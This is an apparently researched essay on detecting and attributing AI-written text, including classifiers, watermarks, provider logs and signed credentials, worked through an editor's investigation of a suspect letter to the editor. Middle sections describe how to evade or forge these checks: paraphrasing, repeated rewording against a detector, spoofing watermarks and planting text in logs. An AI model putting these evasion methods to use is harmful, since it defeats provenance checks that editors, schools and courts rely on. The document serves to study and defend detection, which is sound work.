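Accuracy also depends on whether the true author is among the candidates. Suppose a program has learned to tell apart ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral's models, and gets 90% of their letters right. If three letters in ten come from other models, it will name the wrong source for all three, because it can only choose from its list. Its overall accuracy falls to 63%, and the editor can't tell from its answers which letters are affected. A program can have a "none of these" option for texts that don't resemble any known model closely enough. This requires a threshold for how close is close enough, and a new release from a known company may be as hard to recognise as a model from an unknown one, as GPT-5 was for classifiers trained on GPT-4.

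Further training blurs the categories that a classifier assigns texts to. Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, and its style moves toward those examples. When another model wrote the examples, the process is a form of distillation, and the new model picks up some of the other model's habits. Researchers made Vicuna, for example, by training Meta's Llama on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Pangram detected 99.85% of Vicuna's texts as AI-generated in Emi and Spero's test, without having trained on them. But attributing Vicuna's style to either Meta or OpenAI would be only partly right, because its parameters came from Meta's model and it learned its manner of answering from OpenAI's.

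A guess at the model mainly helps the editor decide which provider to ask. If a letter reads like Claude's work, she might start with Anthropic's watermark detector and treat the result as her evidence on whether the letter came from an Anthropic model.

### The dispute over whether detection is possible

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that there is a limit to how well any classifier can perform, however it is trained. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. For any set of possible texts, the chance that an AI text belongs to it may differ from the chance that a human text does, and TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if people and models are equally likely to write each possible text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

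The letters that a classifier flags are one such collection. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Averaging this ceiling over every false positive rate from 0 to 1, with the detection rate capped at 100%, gives the bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
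|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The bound holds for any two sources of text, including one person and a model that imitates them. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that better models bring TV closer to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They simplified the problem by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing the order in which the groups appeared in web pages and in text from four sizes of GPT-2. The distance was smaller for larger models.

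GPT-2 was trained only to continue web text, while current chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that training on ratings might mean more capable models no longer write more like people. A chatbot that has learned to give polite, well-organised answers can be more capable than GPT-2 but easier to recognise.

Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the bound but objected to applying it to a single short text. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of people's. For one sentence, judged on that feature alone, TV is 0.2. Flagging a ten-sentence letter when at least eight sentences have the feature catches 17% of AI letters and wrongly flags 1.2% of human ones. With a hundred sentences and a threshold of 52, the detection rate is about 96% and the false positive rate about 1%. The difference per sentence is the same,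 but chance has much less effect on the proportion of sentences with the feature in a longer text, as it does when a watermark detector counts favoured tokens.

In general, for n independent samples,

TV(n) = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n)),

where I, the Chernoff information, measures how much each sample helps to separate the two sources, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n. TV(n) approaches 1 as n grows unless the sources are identical. To reach a target AUROC of A, the best possible detector needs a number of samples of the order of

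(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A)),

so halving the distance roughly quadruples the text required. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried this with a simple classifier on real passages, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source.

The reply holds only if all the samples come from the same source, and its basic version also requires them to be independent. Sentences in one letter share a subject and a tone, so each adds less evidence than a new letter would, and a second formula in the paper raises the number of samples required to account for this. The result also describes the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities of people and the model writing any given text. Real classifiers can only approximate these. Ghosal and colleagues also object to the other side's model because it treats all human writing as one distribution, when people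 write in very different ways.

Both results can be true, and which one applies depends on how much text there is. The editor, with a 150-word letter, could ask the sender for earlier ones, but those help only if the same source produced them all, and a resident may have written last year's letter alone and this year's with ChatGPT. If forty letters under forty names came from one campaign, she could test them together, although a few genuine ones among them would weaken the result.

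The bound also helps to interpret the 2026 tests. TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so if a classifier separates two kinds of text well, they must be far apart. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier for Muse-Glimmer, trained on that model's own rewrites, caught 97.4% at a 1% false positive rate, so the TV between those rewrites and human abstracts was about 0.96 or more. Pangram caught only a fifth of the same model's rewrites. The theoretical limit can't explain that failure, because the texts were distinguishable and Pangram's engineers had not yet trained it to detect the difference.

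On this evidence, the convergence that Sadasivan and colleagues expected has not happened for the plain output of the models in these tests. Their argument is stronger for imitation. When Epoch AI gave the models five passages to imitate, all three classifiers missed more of their output, and a sender with more of one person's writing could increase the misses further.

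## What happens when someone hides or fakes the origin

Many people who send a newspaper a letter written by a chatbot edit it first, even if only to add their street name or cut a sentence that doesn't sound like them. A few reword the whole letter so that nobody can trace it. Others may want to make a letter written by a person look machine-made, to discredit the resident who signed it or to blame the company that runs the model.

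### One paraphraser against four methods

Krishna and colleagues proposed log search as an answer to rewording. To test it against strong rewording, they trained a model called DIPPER on 6.3 million pairs of passages. Each pair contained two translators' English versions of the same part of a novel. One setting controls how many words DIPPER changes (at 20, roughly 20% of them), and another controls how far it reorders the content.

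They ran DIPPER on 300-token answers that GPT-2 had written to open-ended questions, and set every detector to flag 1% of human answers.

| Rewording | Log search (BM25) | Watermark | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 59.2% | 74.9% |
| About 60% of words changed | 99.2% | 71.1% | 31.3% | 15.8% |
| The same, with heavy reordering | 97.8% | 55.8% | 32.7% | 7.6% |

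The rewording changed the meaning only a little. Even at the heaviest setting, 96.2% of the answers stayed closer in meaning to their originals than two human translations of the same paragraph are to each other on average.

The log in this test held only GPT-2's 3,000 answers, so it was a much easier case than the 15-million-text logs. Still, the order of the columns fits how the methods work. BM25 needs only enough shared names and unusual words to find the stored answer. The watermark detector needs the model's word choices, and DIPPER replaced more than half of them. DetectGPT depends on nearly every word being one that GPT-2 rated as likely, so even the mildest setting cut its detection rate to 45.7%, while the watermark detector's rate was still 98.9%.

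By contrast, the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier fell a lot at the mildest setting and hardly at all after that. On answers by GPT-3.5, it fell only from 40.5% to 38.1% under the heaviest rewording. This is likely because DIPPER is also a language model, so a classifier trained to recognise AI prose in general can still pick up on some features of its output. Such a classifier has much less to recognise when a person rewords the text by hand.

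The classifier figures are a poor guide to the tools the editor would use today. In a companion test, the 2023 version of GPTZero detected 13.9% of GPT-2's passages before any rewording, far below what the current version achieves on much better models. The comparison between the log and the watermark is less dated, though it used an early watermark that raised the scores of favoured words.

### What a few synonyms do to textGrain

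OpenAI's tests of textGrain show that ordinary editing can make a modern watermark much harder to detect. The detector found the watermark in 92% of 400-token passages before editing, 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced 25%.

That is a much steeper fall than in 2023, when the watermark was still at 98.9% after DIPPER had changed about a fifth of the words. Some of the difference comes from the models, since GPT-2's next-word predictions are less certain than a current model's, which leaves more room for a watermark. The early watermark was also stronger. It changed the model's average word probabilities, which Puccetti lists as a risk to quality and textGrain avoids.

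Most of the damage probably comes from the neighbouring words. In SynthID-Text's standard version, the seed for each token depends on the four tokens before it. Changing one token therefore scrambles its own score and the next four as well. If someone changes a share e of the tokens at random, the share of scores that survive is

(1 − e)^5,

which is 59% when e is 10% and only 24% when e is 25%.

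In the one-round scheme, if every word choice is as open as the one between "overcast" and "grey", an unedited 400-token passage has about 247 favoured tokens on average, against a threshold of 224, and is detected 99% of the time. Changing a tenth of the tokens lowers the average to 228 and the detection rate to about 67%. Changing a quarter lowers them to 211 and 11%. textGrain works differently and may use a different window, so the near match with OpenAI's 66% is partly luck, but the shape of the decline is the same. For a 200-token letter, the calculated detection rates are 85% before editing, 36% after a tenth of the tokens change and 6% after a quarter.

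Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, asked whether a better detector could recover the loss. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing. The model's uncertainty about each token, meaning one minus the probability of its top choice, is n^(−q). For textGrain in its basic form, no detector works reliably on long texts unless

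p + q < 1/2.

For Aaronson's method, in which the key settles each word completely, the condition is the looser 2p + q < 1.

If a text has 10,000 tokens and the model was about 90% sure of each one, q is 1/4. Detecting textGrain then requires p below 1/4, so more than about 10% of the tokens must survive the editing. Aaronson's method needs only about 3%. These figures ignore constant factors and describe how detection scales, so they shouldn't be read as thresholds for a short letter. When the model has many plausible choices for each token, q is 0 and both methods need the same share of tokens to survive. textGrain's disadvantage therefore matters most for predictable text, which is already hard to watermark.

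Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this weakness to the fixed number of sets of random numbers textGrain chooses from at each word, not to the entropy budget. They construct a toy watermark that uses the same amount of randomness and remains detectable where textGrain is not. They also propose a different detector that uses the same token scores and, in theory, misses fewer edited texts as the texts get longer. OpenAI could adopt something similar without changing the watermark.

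Other designs tolerate far more editing. Puccetti cites work by Kuditipudi and colleagues in which the detector recognised marked text from as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits had replaced up to half of them. Their scheme takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence instead of the preceding words, so changing one word does not disrupt the mark in the words around it. Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer texts, because people who reword a passage tend to keep some stretches of it intact. In one test of an early watermark, the detector still found the mark after strong rewording by hand, but it needed 800 tokens on average at a threshold that allowed one false positive in 100,000.

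There is only a general assurance about Claude's watermark. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that Anthropic says the mark can survive some copying and light editing.

### Rewording more than once

DIPPER reworded each answer once. Sadasivan and colleagues ran the reworded text through a paraphraser several more times and found that this weakened log search as well as watermarks. Each pass replaces some of the names, figures and phrases that BM25 relies on, so the similarity score drifts down towards that of an unrelated text on the same subject. Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that there is a theoretical limit on detection, but Krishna and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't apply to log search, because a search of stored outputs works however human the model's prose becomes.

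Krishna and colleagues considered paraphrasing a text repeatedly with DIPPER, but expected the meaning to drift too far. How much that drift matters depends on the sender. A student who needs a correct account of photosynthesis can't let the meaning change, but someone who wants a letter against the bus lanes may not care if the third version makes a slightly different complaint from the first. After enough changes, it is hard to say that it is still the same letter.

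Rewording becomes more effective if the sender can see the detector's answer. Krishna and colleagues described producing several versions and keeping one that passes, but did not test this because it requires access to the detector. Suppose each version of a letter independently has a 55.8% chance of being caught, the same as the watermarked answers above. The chance that ten versions are all caught is 0.558^10, or about 0.3%. For log search, at 97.8%, it is about 80%, so the sender would still succeed one time in five. Versions of one letter resemble each other, which makes the true gain smaller, but detection rates for a single blind attempt still overstate how well a detector works when senders can check their text against it.

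OpenAI lets only approved researchers and organisations use its watermark detector. One reason, as Li Xiang told 樊, is that an attacker with unlimited access could submit a text and revise it until the watermark disappeared. He thinks OpenAI should still restrict who can use the detector and how often, even if it widens access later. He expects textGrain to catch mainly people who copy and paste text unchanged, and to do little against careful rewriting.

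Companies that sell classifiers to the public can't keep the classifiers' answers secret in the same way. An evader can also use those answers to train a model to write text that the classifier accepts. Puccetti cites a 2025 study by Pedrotti and colleagues in which open models trained for this purpose evaded detection systems. A person with such a model no longer needs to test each letter.

Developers can respond by adding reworded texts to the classifier's training data, as they do with the output of new models. RADAR, a method Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further by training a detector and a paraphraser against each other, so that the detector faces increasingly effective paraphrases. Puccetti mentions the method but still regards paraphrasing as an open problem for classifiers. Each round of training protects against the kinds of paraphrasing used in that round. Because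 a published text doesn't change, a later version of the classifier may recognise paraphrasing that an earlier version missed.

### Editing, translation and evasion compared

People can destroy the evidence without intending to deceive anyone. The table shows how each kind of change would affect a ChatGPT letter, using measured rates where they exist and otherwise inferences from how the method works.

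| What happened to the letter | Log search | Credential on the file | Watermark | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed one word in ten | Still a close match | Hash no longer matches | From 92% to 66% at 400 tokens | Probably little change |
| Another company's model translated it | Few shared words left, mostly names | Gone | Original gone; the translator's mark may appear | Probably still "AI" |
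| DIPPER reworded it heavily | 97.8% in a small log | Gone | 55.8% for a 2023 scheme | 7.6% to 32.7% in 2023 |
| A person rewrote it from memory | Depends on surviving details | Gone | Gone | Probably "human" |

Translation removes an ordinary watermark completely, since no token of the original remains in the new text. Researchers have tried to prevent this by choosing the favoured words according to the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. Puccetti describes one such scheme, XSIR, which was designed to resist translation. None of the three companies describes its deployed watermark as working this way.

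A mainstream chatbot used to translate or reword a text may leave its own evidence. A letter that ChatGPT composed and Claude translated would carry Claude's watermark and might be in both companies' logs. The editor could then correctly conclude that an AI model was involved but misidentify the one that composed the letter. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues expected sophisticated evaders to avoid this problem by using a private paraphraser. Few residents will go to that trouble, and a resident who runs rewording software at home could just as easily have written the letter with an open-weight model.

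### Adding words to a marked text

Faking a text's origin can be simple. Suppose a resident asks Claude for a letter, and someone replaces ten tokens of it with an accusation that a named councillor took bribes. Puccetti calls this a spoofing attack. The provider's watermark is still in the text, so the company appears to have produced a libel that its model never wrote.

A change like this has little effect on the test. If the ten new tokens are consecutive, they disrupt their own scores and those of the next four tokens, leaving 186 of the letter's 200 scores intact. In the one-round scheme, the average number of favoured tokens falls from about 124 to 122, against a threshold of 117, and the detection rate falls from 85% to 79%. Spreading the same number of changed words through the letter would weaken the watermark far more and do the councillor far less harm.

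Puccetti mentions Bileve, a design that tries to catch such alterations by embedding a signature at two levels, one meant to survive changes and the other to reveal them. In a 200-token letter, though, a detector has little text from which to determine where the mark starts and stops. The company's best answer to the accusation would be its stored copy of the original letter.

### Imitating a watermark

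Someone can also put a provider's watermark on text that the provider's model didn't generate. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) describes researchers who sent many requests to models that watermark their output and compared the answers with normal text. This let them estimate which words each watermark favoured without seeing the key. Across five watermarks, about 80% of their attempts to pass off text as watermarked succeeded. Knowing roughly which words were favoured also made it easier to remove a watermark.

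That figure can't be assumed to hold for textGrain or SynthID-Text, because the 2024 researchers attacked schemes that consistently favour certain words, a pattern that shows up when many outputs are averaged. Puccetti also describes a watermark by Christ and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect without the key, even by sending the model any requests they like, so nobody without the key can learn its pattern from the text. It is an open question how close the deployed watermarks come to that standard. A public detector would make the pattern easier to learn, since a forger could use it to check each guess.

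A watermark may also appear on the wrong text without any forger, because a model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark. Sander and colleagues called such models "radioactive" in 2024 and, according to Puccetti, found that marking 5% of the training text was enough for a statistically significant signal. An earlier method, published by Tang and colleagues in 2023, needed only 1%. A company that trained its chatbot on Claude's answers might then sell a product whose output tests faintly positive for Claude's watermark, though no Anthropic model generated the text.

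### Planting a human text in a log

Someone can also forge a match in a log search. An opponent of the resident who wrote the letter could paste it into a chatbot and ask for it back unchanged. The provider's log would then contain the letter word for word, with a similarity of 1, so no threshold could distinguish it from a letter the model had composed. Song and Shahabi ruled out planted text in their definition of an ideal record, but a real log search needs some way to recognise it.

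Innocent users can cause the same false match, as they do with proofreading. The editor might cause one herself if she pastes the letter into ChatGPT to ask whether it looks machine-made and the reply quotes most of it.

Two further records, the time of generation and the user's prompt, would expose nearly all such cases. A stored text dated after the letter reached the newspaper can't be its source, so the editor should ask for a search that ends when the letter arrived. If the model merely repeated the letter, the prompt would contain all of it. A forger who got hold of the letter before the resident sent it could pass the time check, but the prompt would still expose the forgery unless the provider keeps only its models' outputs.

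The watermark offers a separate check, because a model leaves almost no watermark signal in text it copies. A perfect match in the log with a negative watermark test therefore suggests copying, although about one in five letters of this length that ChatGPT really wrote would give the same results even if they were watermarked.

### A valid credential on a misleading file

A forger can't produce a provider's signature without the private key, so a credential is the hardest of these records to fake. But someone can still get a genuine signature on a misleading file.

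If someone types a letter himself and asks a chatbot to save it as a PDF, the provider's software may label the file as AI-generated, because it can't tell whether he or the chatbot wrote the words. If a resident pastes a letter written by ChatGPT into a word processor that signs documents, the resulting credential truthfully records that a person created a file in that program. Both files pass every check, and their records are accurate about the file but mislead an editor about who wrote the text.

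A credential is strong evidence of which program handled a file, but it is evidence of who chose the words only to the extent that the program could detect where they came from. Better software could help by recording whether text was typed or pasted, but a person can still retype a letter from another screen.

### Writing like a model

A text classifier judges style, which anyone can imitate without a key or even a computer. A person could write a letter in the even, well-organised style of a chatbot, and a developer could fine-tune an open-weight model on one company's answers until it wrote like that company's model. A sender can also make a model's text resemble a real person's by giving the model samples of that person's writing. Epoch AI made all three classifiers miss more AI text this way.

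Accidental resemblance to AI writing matters more here than deliberate deception. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day may begin to write like a chatbot. Goedecke (2026), a commentator on software, had argued in an earlier post that detection tools cannot prove that a text is AI-generated. That is right if "prove" means giving the kind of assurance a valid digital signature gives. With a watermark, the provider knows how often a text written without the key would pass by chance and can set the threshold accordingly. A classifier's false positive rate is an average over the human texts it was tested on, so it may not hold for a person who has picked up the style.

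### Why marks that survive editing are easier to forge

Puccetti's study for the European Commission treats removing a mark and forging one as parts of the same problem. It measures robustness, or how well a mark survives editing, and reliability, which includes how hard the mark is to learn and forge. The study finds that existing techniques come close to meeting each requirement separately, but that none meets them all. The marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove.

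The altered bus-lane letter shows why. If a mark stays valid after someone changes "the council ignored residents" to "the council cheated residents", it attributes to the provider's model a sentence the model never produced. If the edit invalidates the mark, anyone can remove it by changing a word. A credential on a file works the second way, since changing a single comma breaks the link between the manifest and the text.

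A watermark designer can balance secrecy against resistance to editing by choosing how many earlier tokens determine the favoured words. A longer window of earlier tokens hides the pattern better but makes the watermark easier to damage by editing. If the favoured words depended on no earlier tokens, changing a word would spoil only its own score, and 75% of the scores would survive a 25% edit, compared with 24% for a window of four. But the same words would be favoured in every text, and an outsider could discover them by counting which words the model overuses.

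The file labels that China requires are among the more robust ways to mark a text's origin. According to 樊, providers there must put the type of content, their own name or code, and a content number in a file's metadata, and this label remains when someone rewrites the text. That is useful if a student rewrites an AI essay inside the same file. But unless something also ties the label to the exact words, it will also remain when someone replaces the essay with a different one.

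Current methods of measuring meaning are too imprecise for marks based on meaning to escape the dilemma, although in principle such marks could survive synonyms and break when the sense changes. "The council took bribes" and "the council took no bribes" share their subject and nearly all their words, and embedding models often place such pairs close together. A scheme loose enough to accept a full paraphrase would probably also accept a missing "no".

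Puccetti cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who proved that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker can judge whether a text is still good and can make small changes that often keep it good. Enough of these changes will eventually produce an equally good text without the mark, even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the scheme. Both assumptions are plausible for a letter to the editor, but less so for a long technical report, where the attacker may be unable to tell whether a change has introduced an error.

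### Does combining methods help?

Adding a signed credential to a watermarked text combines a mark that can't be forged with one that is harder to remove. Puccetti recommends using both for general-purpose chatbots but says that the combination doesn't fully make up for the weaknesses of each. A forger can delete the credential and then alter the text. The watermark then remains on words that the provider's model didn't write, just as if the provider had never signed the file.

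When the editor combines two tests, she has to choose between making forgery harder and making evasion harder. If she accepts a letter as Claude's only when the credential and the watermark agree, a forger has to fake both, but an evader has to remove only one. If she accepts either, a forger has to fake only one and an evader has to remove both. If two tests each catch 60% of AI letters and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both catches 36% of AI letters and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, while accepting either catches 84% and wrongly flags about 2%. In practice the errors won't be independent, because heavy rewording defeats a watermark and some classifiers at the same time.

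Li Xiang hopes to combine a watermark's signal with the statistical features that classifiers use, but also sees technical obstacles to this. The combination would help with lightly edited text but not much with forgery, because style is the easiest thing to fake and would add little support to a doubtful watermark.

Combining a watermark with a log works better than combining it with a credential, because a log contains the original words. If the provider finds its watermark in the letter that accuses the councillor, it can look up the stored version and show that the accusation wasn't in it. An imitated watermark would have no matching log entry, and a planted letter would have an entry but probably no watermark. Rewording also weakens the log search much less than it weakens the watermark. This pair comes closest to both surviving edits and resisting forgery, because some of the evidence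 is stored outside the text.

Checking both the watermark and the log still fails if the text came from an open-weight model, has been reworded repeatedly, or came from a chat that is no longer in the log. It also leaves the editor depending on a company with a stake in the answer. If a letter contains a libel and carries ChatGPT's watermark, OpenAI holds both the watermark key and the log, and it would prefer to find that someone else added the libel.

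## Weighing the results and stating a finding

After a positive test, the probability that a model wrote the bus-lane letter still depends partly on the base rate, the share of AI-written letters among those the editor tests.

### Ten thousand letters

Suppose she tests 10,000 letters with a method that detects 80% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1% of the letters are AI-written, the method catches 80 of those 100. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 letters that people wrote. Only 80 of the 179 flagged letters, or 45%, are AI-written, so a flagged letter is slightly more likely to have been written by a person.

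If 20% of the letters are AI-written, the same test flags 1,600 of the 2,000 AI letters and 80 of the 8,000 human ones, and 95% of its flags are correct. In general, with a base rate b, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F,

P(AI-written, if flagged) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

When senders edit their letters, the detection rate (D) falls and the false positive rate (F) stays the same. OpenAI's watermark detector detected only 17% of 400-token passages after testers replaced a quarter of the words. The table shows the probability that a flagged letter is AI-written at each detection rate, with a false positive rate of 1%.

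| Base rate | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 15% |
| 5% | 81% | 47% |
| 20% | 95% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% |

If 20% of letters are AI-written, even a test that misses five in six of them is right about four times out of five when it flags one. The larger disadvantage of such a test is that she learns little when a letter passes. The chance that the letter is AI-written is then 17%, only slightly below the 20% base rate, compared with 5% for the better test.

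The same calculation applies to academic conferences. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, apply an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate to 20,000 submissions. If 1% of authors broke the rules on AI, the detector flags 160 of them and 198 authors who complied. At a looser threshold with a 5% false positive rate, it flags 990 authors who complied.

The editor has to estimate her own base rate. The nearest published figure comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, in which a classifier flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces at three national papers between June and September 2025. Few of those are likely to be false alarms, since the classifier flagged only 5 of 5,029 pieces published before December 2022. But the 4.56% covers only pieces that editors had already chosen to print, and it is more than a year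 old. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of pages across the web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026.

Her own post is a better guide. If the test flags a share f of last month's letters, the base rate is roughly

b = (f − F) / (D − F).

With 12% flagged, that comes to 11/79, or about 14%.

Some classifiers report a percentage instead of a flag. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, the share of sentences that look like AI text, or a rescaled score. Even a true probability depends on the base rate assumed in calibration. If engineers calibrated the tool on equal numbers of human and AI texts, 98% means odds of 49 to 1. Where only 1% of letters are AI-written, the same result gives odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33%.

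### Combining tests with likelihood ratios

Odds also make it easy to combine tests. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The editor multiplies the odds by each result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is for an AI-written letter than for a human one:

new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

For the example test, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80%/1% = 80, and a pass has a ratio of 20%/99%, or about 0.2. Starting from a probability of 1%, one flag gives odds of 80 to 99, which is the 45% in the table. A flag from a second, independent test of the same quality gives 6,400 to 99, or 98%. If the second test passes the letter instead, the odds are 16 to 99, or 14%.

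A score contains more information than a yes or no. In the one-round watermark scheme, about 62% of the tokens in marked text are favoured, compared with 50% in other text. If k of the letter's 200 tokens are favoured, then

LR = (0.618/0.5)^k × (0.382/0.5)^(200 − k).

This is about 12 at the detection threshold of 117 favoured tokens, and about 540 at 125. Both counts are positive results, but from a 1% base rate 117 makes the letter only about 10% likely to be marked text, and 125 makes it 85%. (The formula assumes that every word choice was equally open.)

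Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose both classifiers treat formal phrasing as a sign of AI. The first has flagged 80 AI letters and 99 human ones, and the second flags 90% of those AI letters but also half of the human ones. That leaves 72 AI letters and about 50 human ones, so the probability that a flagged letter is AI-written rises only from 45% to 59%. If the second tool always agreed with the first, the probability would stay at 45%.

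Visokay and colleagues measured how much two detection tools' errors overlap. They ran an open version of Pangram's classifier and Binoculars, a likelihood test, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text was online. The two tools agreed in flagging 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI text, however, the tools' misses were moderately correlated (0.27 on one benchmark). Two "AI" verdicts from such different tools are therefore almost independent evidence, but two "human" verdicts are weaker evidence. The researchers left Pangram's commercial version out of their estimates because its misses overlapped much more with those of the open version, and including both would have counted the same evidence twice.

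Very different detectors can also agree too rarely to be useful. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that, in a test on 400 images, requiring two detectors to agree cut false positives from 28% to 2%. Requiring the two most dissimilar detectors to agree eliminated false positives but identified only 15 of the 200 AI images.

The editor picked out this letter because it read too smoothly. A classifier may react to the same smoothness, so she shouldn't count her suspicion and the classifier's flag as independent evidence.

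A likelihood ratio is also reliable only if its error rates were measured on texts like the one in question. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts, all written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. A detector that flags everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags are not evidence. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram classifier to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A 4.5% false positive rate would lower the ratio for the editor's test from 80 to 18.

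### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose that 20% of letters are AI-written and that half of those come from models whose providers watermark text. Of 10,000 letters, 2,000 are then AI-written, 1,000 of them watermarked. If the detectors find 80% of watermarks and wrongly flag 1% of human letters, they leave 1,200 AI letters and 7,920 human letters unflagged. A letter with no detected watermark therefore still has about a 13% chance (1,200/9,120) of being AI-written.

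A perfect detector would lower that only to 11%, because it could do nothing about the other thousand letters. If senders edit enough to cut detection to 17%, the probability is 19%, almost the base rate. In general, if a share c of AI letters has a mark, a missing mark has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − cD) / (1 − F),

which is 0.61 in the first example. The editor can raise c by asking more providers, but a sender who wants to avoid detection will choose an unmarked model, so for the letters that worry her most c is probably lower than average.

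She learns even less from a missing credential. A letter pasted into an email wouldn't have one no matter who wrote it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Anthropic warns on its help page that text without a detectable mark may still have come from Claude.

### The order of checks

Multiplying the results gives the same answer in any order, so the order of testing depends on cost, fairness and how conclusive each result can be. Before any test, the editor should decide which rule applies and what rate of false accusations she will accept. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that an institution can choose that rate honestly only before it has seen any cases.

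She should then check the file for a credential. The check takes seconds and involves nobody else, and a valid credential can settle which provider signed the file. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* also ranks signed credentials first for images, audio and video, followed by watermarks linked to a credential. It does not treat fingerprints as a way to get high-confidence results.

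Watermark tests come next, if the newspaper has access to the detectors. A positive result identifies a provider, who can state how often unmarked text would test positive by chance.

The classifier comes after the watermark check because it covers letters that no provider marked. Suppose the editor starts with a probability of 20% and finds no credential and no watermark, which lowers it to about 13%. If the classifier then flags the letter with a likelihood ratio of 80, the probability rises to 92%. If it labels the letter human, the probability falls to 3%.

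At 92%, she should ask the sender about the letter before reaching a finding. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen person or machine and can base each question on the last answer. Nobody can question a finished text, but the sender can explain where the traffic figures came from or why the letter singles out Harcourt Street. The answers are evidence that doesn't depend on the wording, although someone who used a model may still know the subject well.

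A log search should come last. It takes the most effort and intrudes most on other people's chats, so a provider will want a good reason to run it. By then the editor may also be able to name a provider and a range of dates, which makes the search more accurate.

The editor's finding should be a claim that the sender can dispute. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia object that a score of 0.87 is not a claim, so an accused author has nothing to rebut. They want a report to give the probability, the kind of text used for calibration and any known weakness, and to allow "insufficient evidence" as a result. The editor might write: "A classifier labelled this letter AI-written. It wrongly flags about 1% of the pre-ChatGPT letters in our archive, and we found no watermark."

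### A student essay, a campaign and a document in court

A university usually has to prove more than that AI generated the text, because its rules may allow some uses of AI and forbid others. Schnell separates four steps: showing that the text resembles AI text, identifying its likely source, establishing what a particular student did, and deciding whether that broke the rules. A classifier helps with the first two at most. A watermark is better evidence of the source, but it can't distinguish drafting from heavy editing. To prove a breach, the university needs evidence of how the student worked, such as a version history, supervised writing or an oral examination.

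The number of essays checked also matters. Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin's AI detector in one term. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) calculates that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. This is an upper limit at that rate because it treats every assessment as human-written. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings on AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence.

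A detector's flag supports the wording "parts of this essay resemble AI-generated text, and we would like to discuss how you wrote it", but not "the student used AI to write the essay". Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a series of steps, from a request for clarification to a sanction, each requiring a higher standard of evidence than the last. They would never let a detector's report justify a sanction on its own.

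The editor needs to prove that one source was behind the forty letters against the bus lanes. If residents had written all forty without AI, a test with 1% false positives would flag five or more only about once in 20,000 such batches. But if 20% of ordinary letters are AI-written, she should expect six or seven flags in any batch of forty. Several flags therefore show that some of the writers used AI, but they may have done so separately.

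Only the claim that one account generated the letters can establish their common source, and only a provider's records can prove it. If the provider reports that one account generated 35 of the letters on one afternoon, the newspaper can write that "one account generated 35 of these 40 letters". It would need other evidence to name the organisation behind the account. Without the provider's records, the newspaper can say only that "several of these letters appear to be AI-written, and we don't know whether they are connected".

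In court, the claim that needs support depends on the dispute. If a councillor sues over an accusation of bribery in a letter, the question may be whether a provider's model wrote that sentence. A watermark can't settle this, but a provider with a complete, dated log can say, "Our model produced this letter on 3 March without the sentence about bribes."

Sometimes it is enough to show that an AI model generated the text. Suppose one side produces a letter dated 2021, and a provider's detector finds a strong watermark that the provider introduced in 2026. The letter can't have existed in its present wording in 2021, whoever wrote it. A detector score that chance would produce once in 3 million letters supports that conclusion far better than a score at the 1% threshold.

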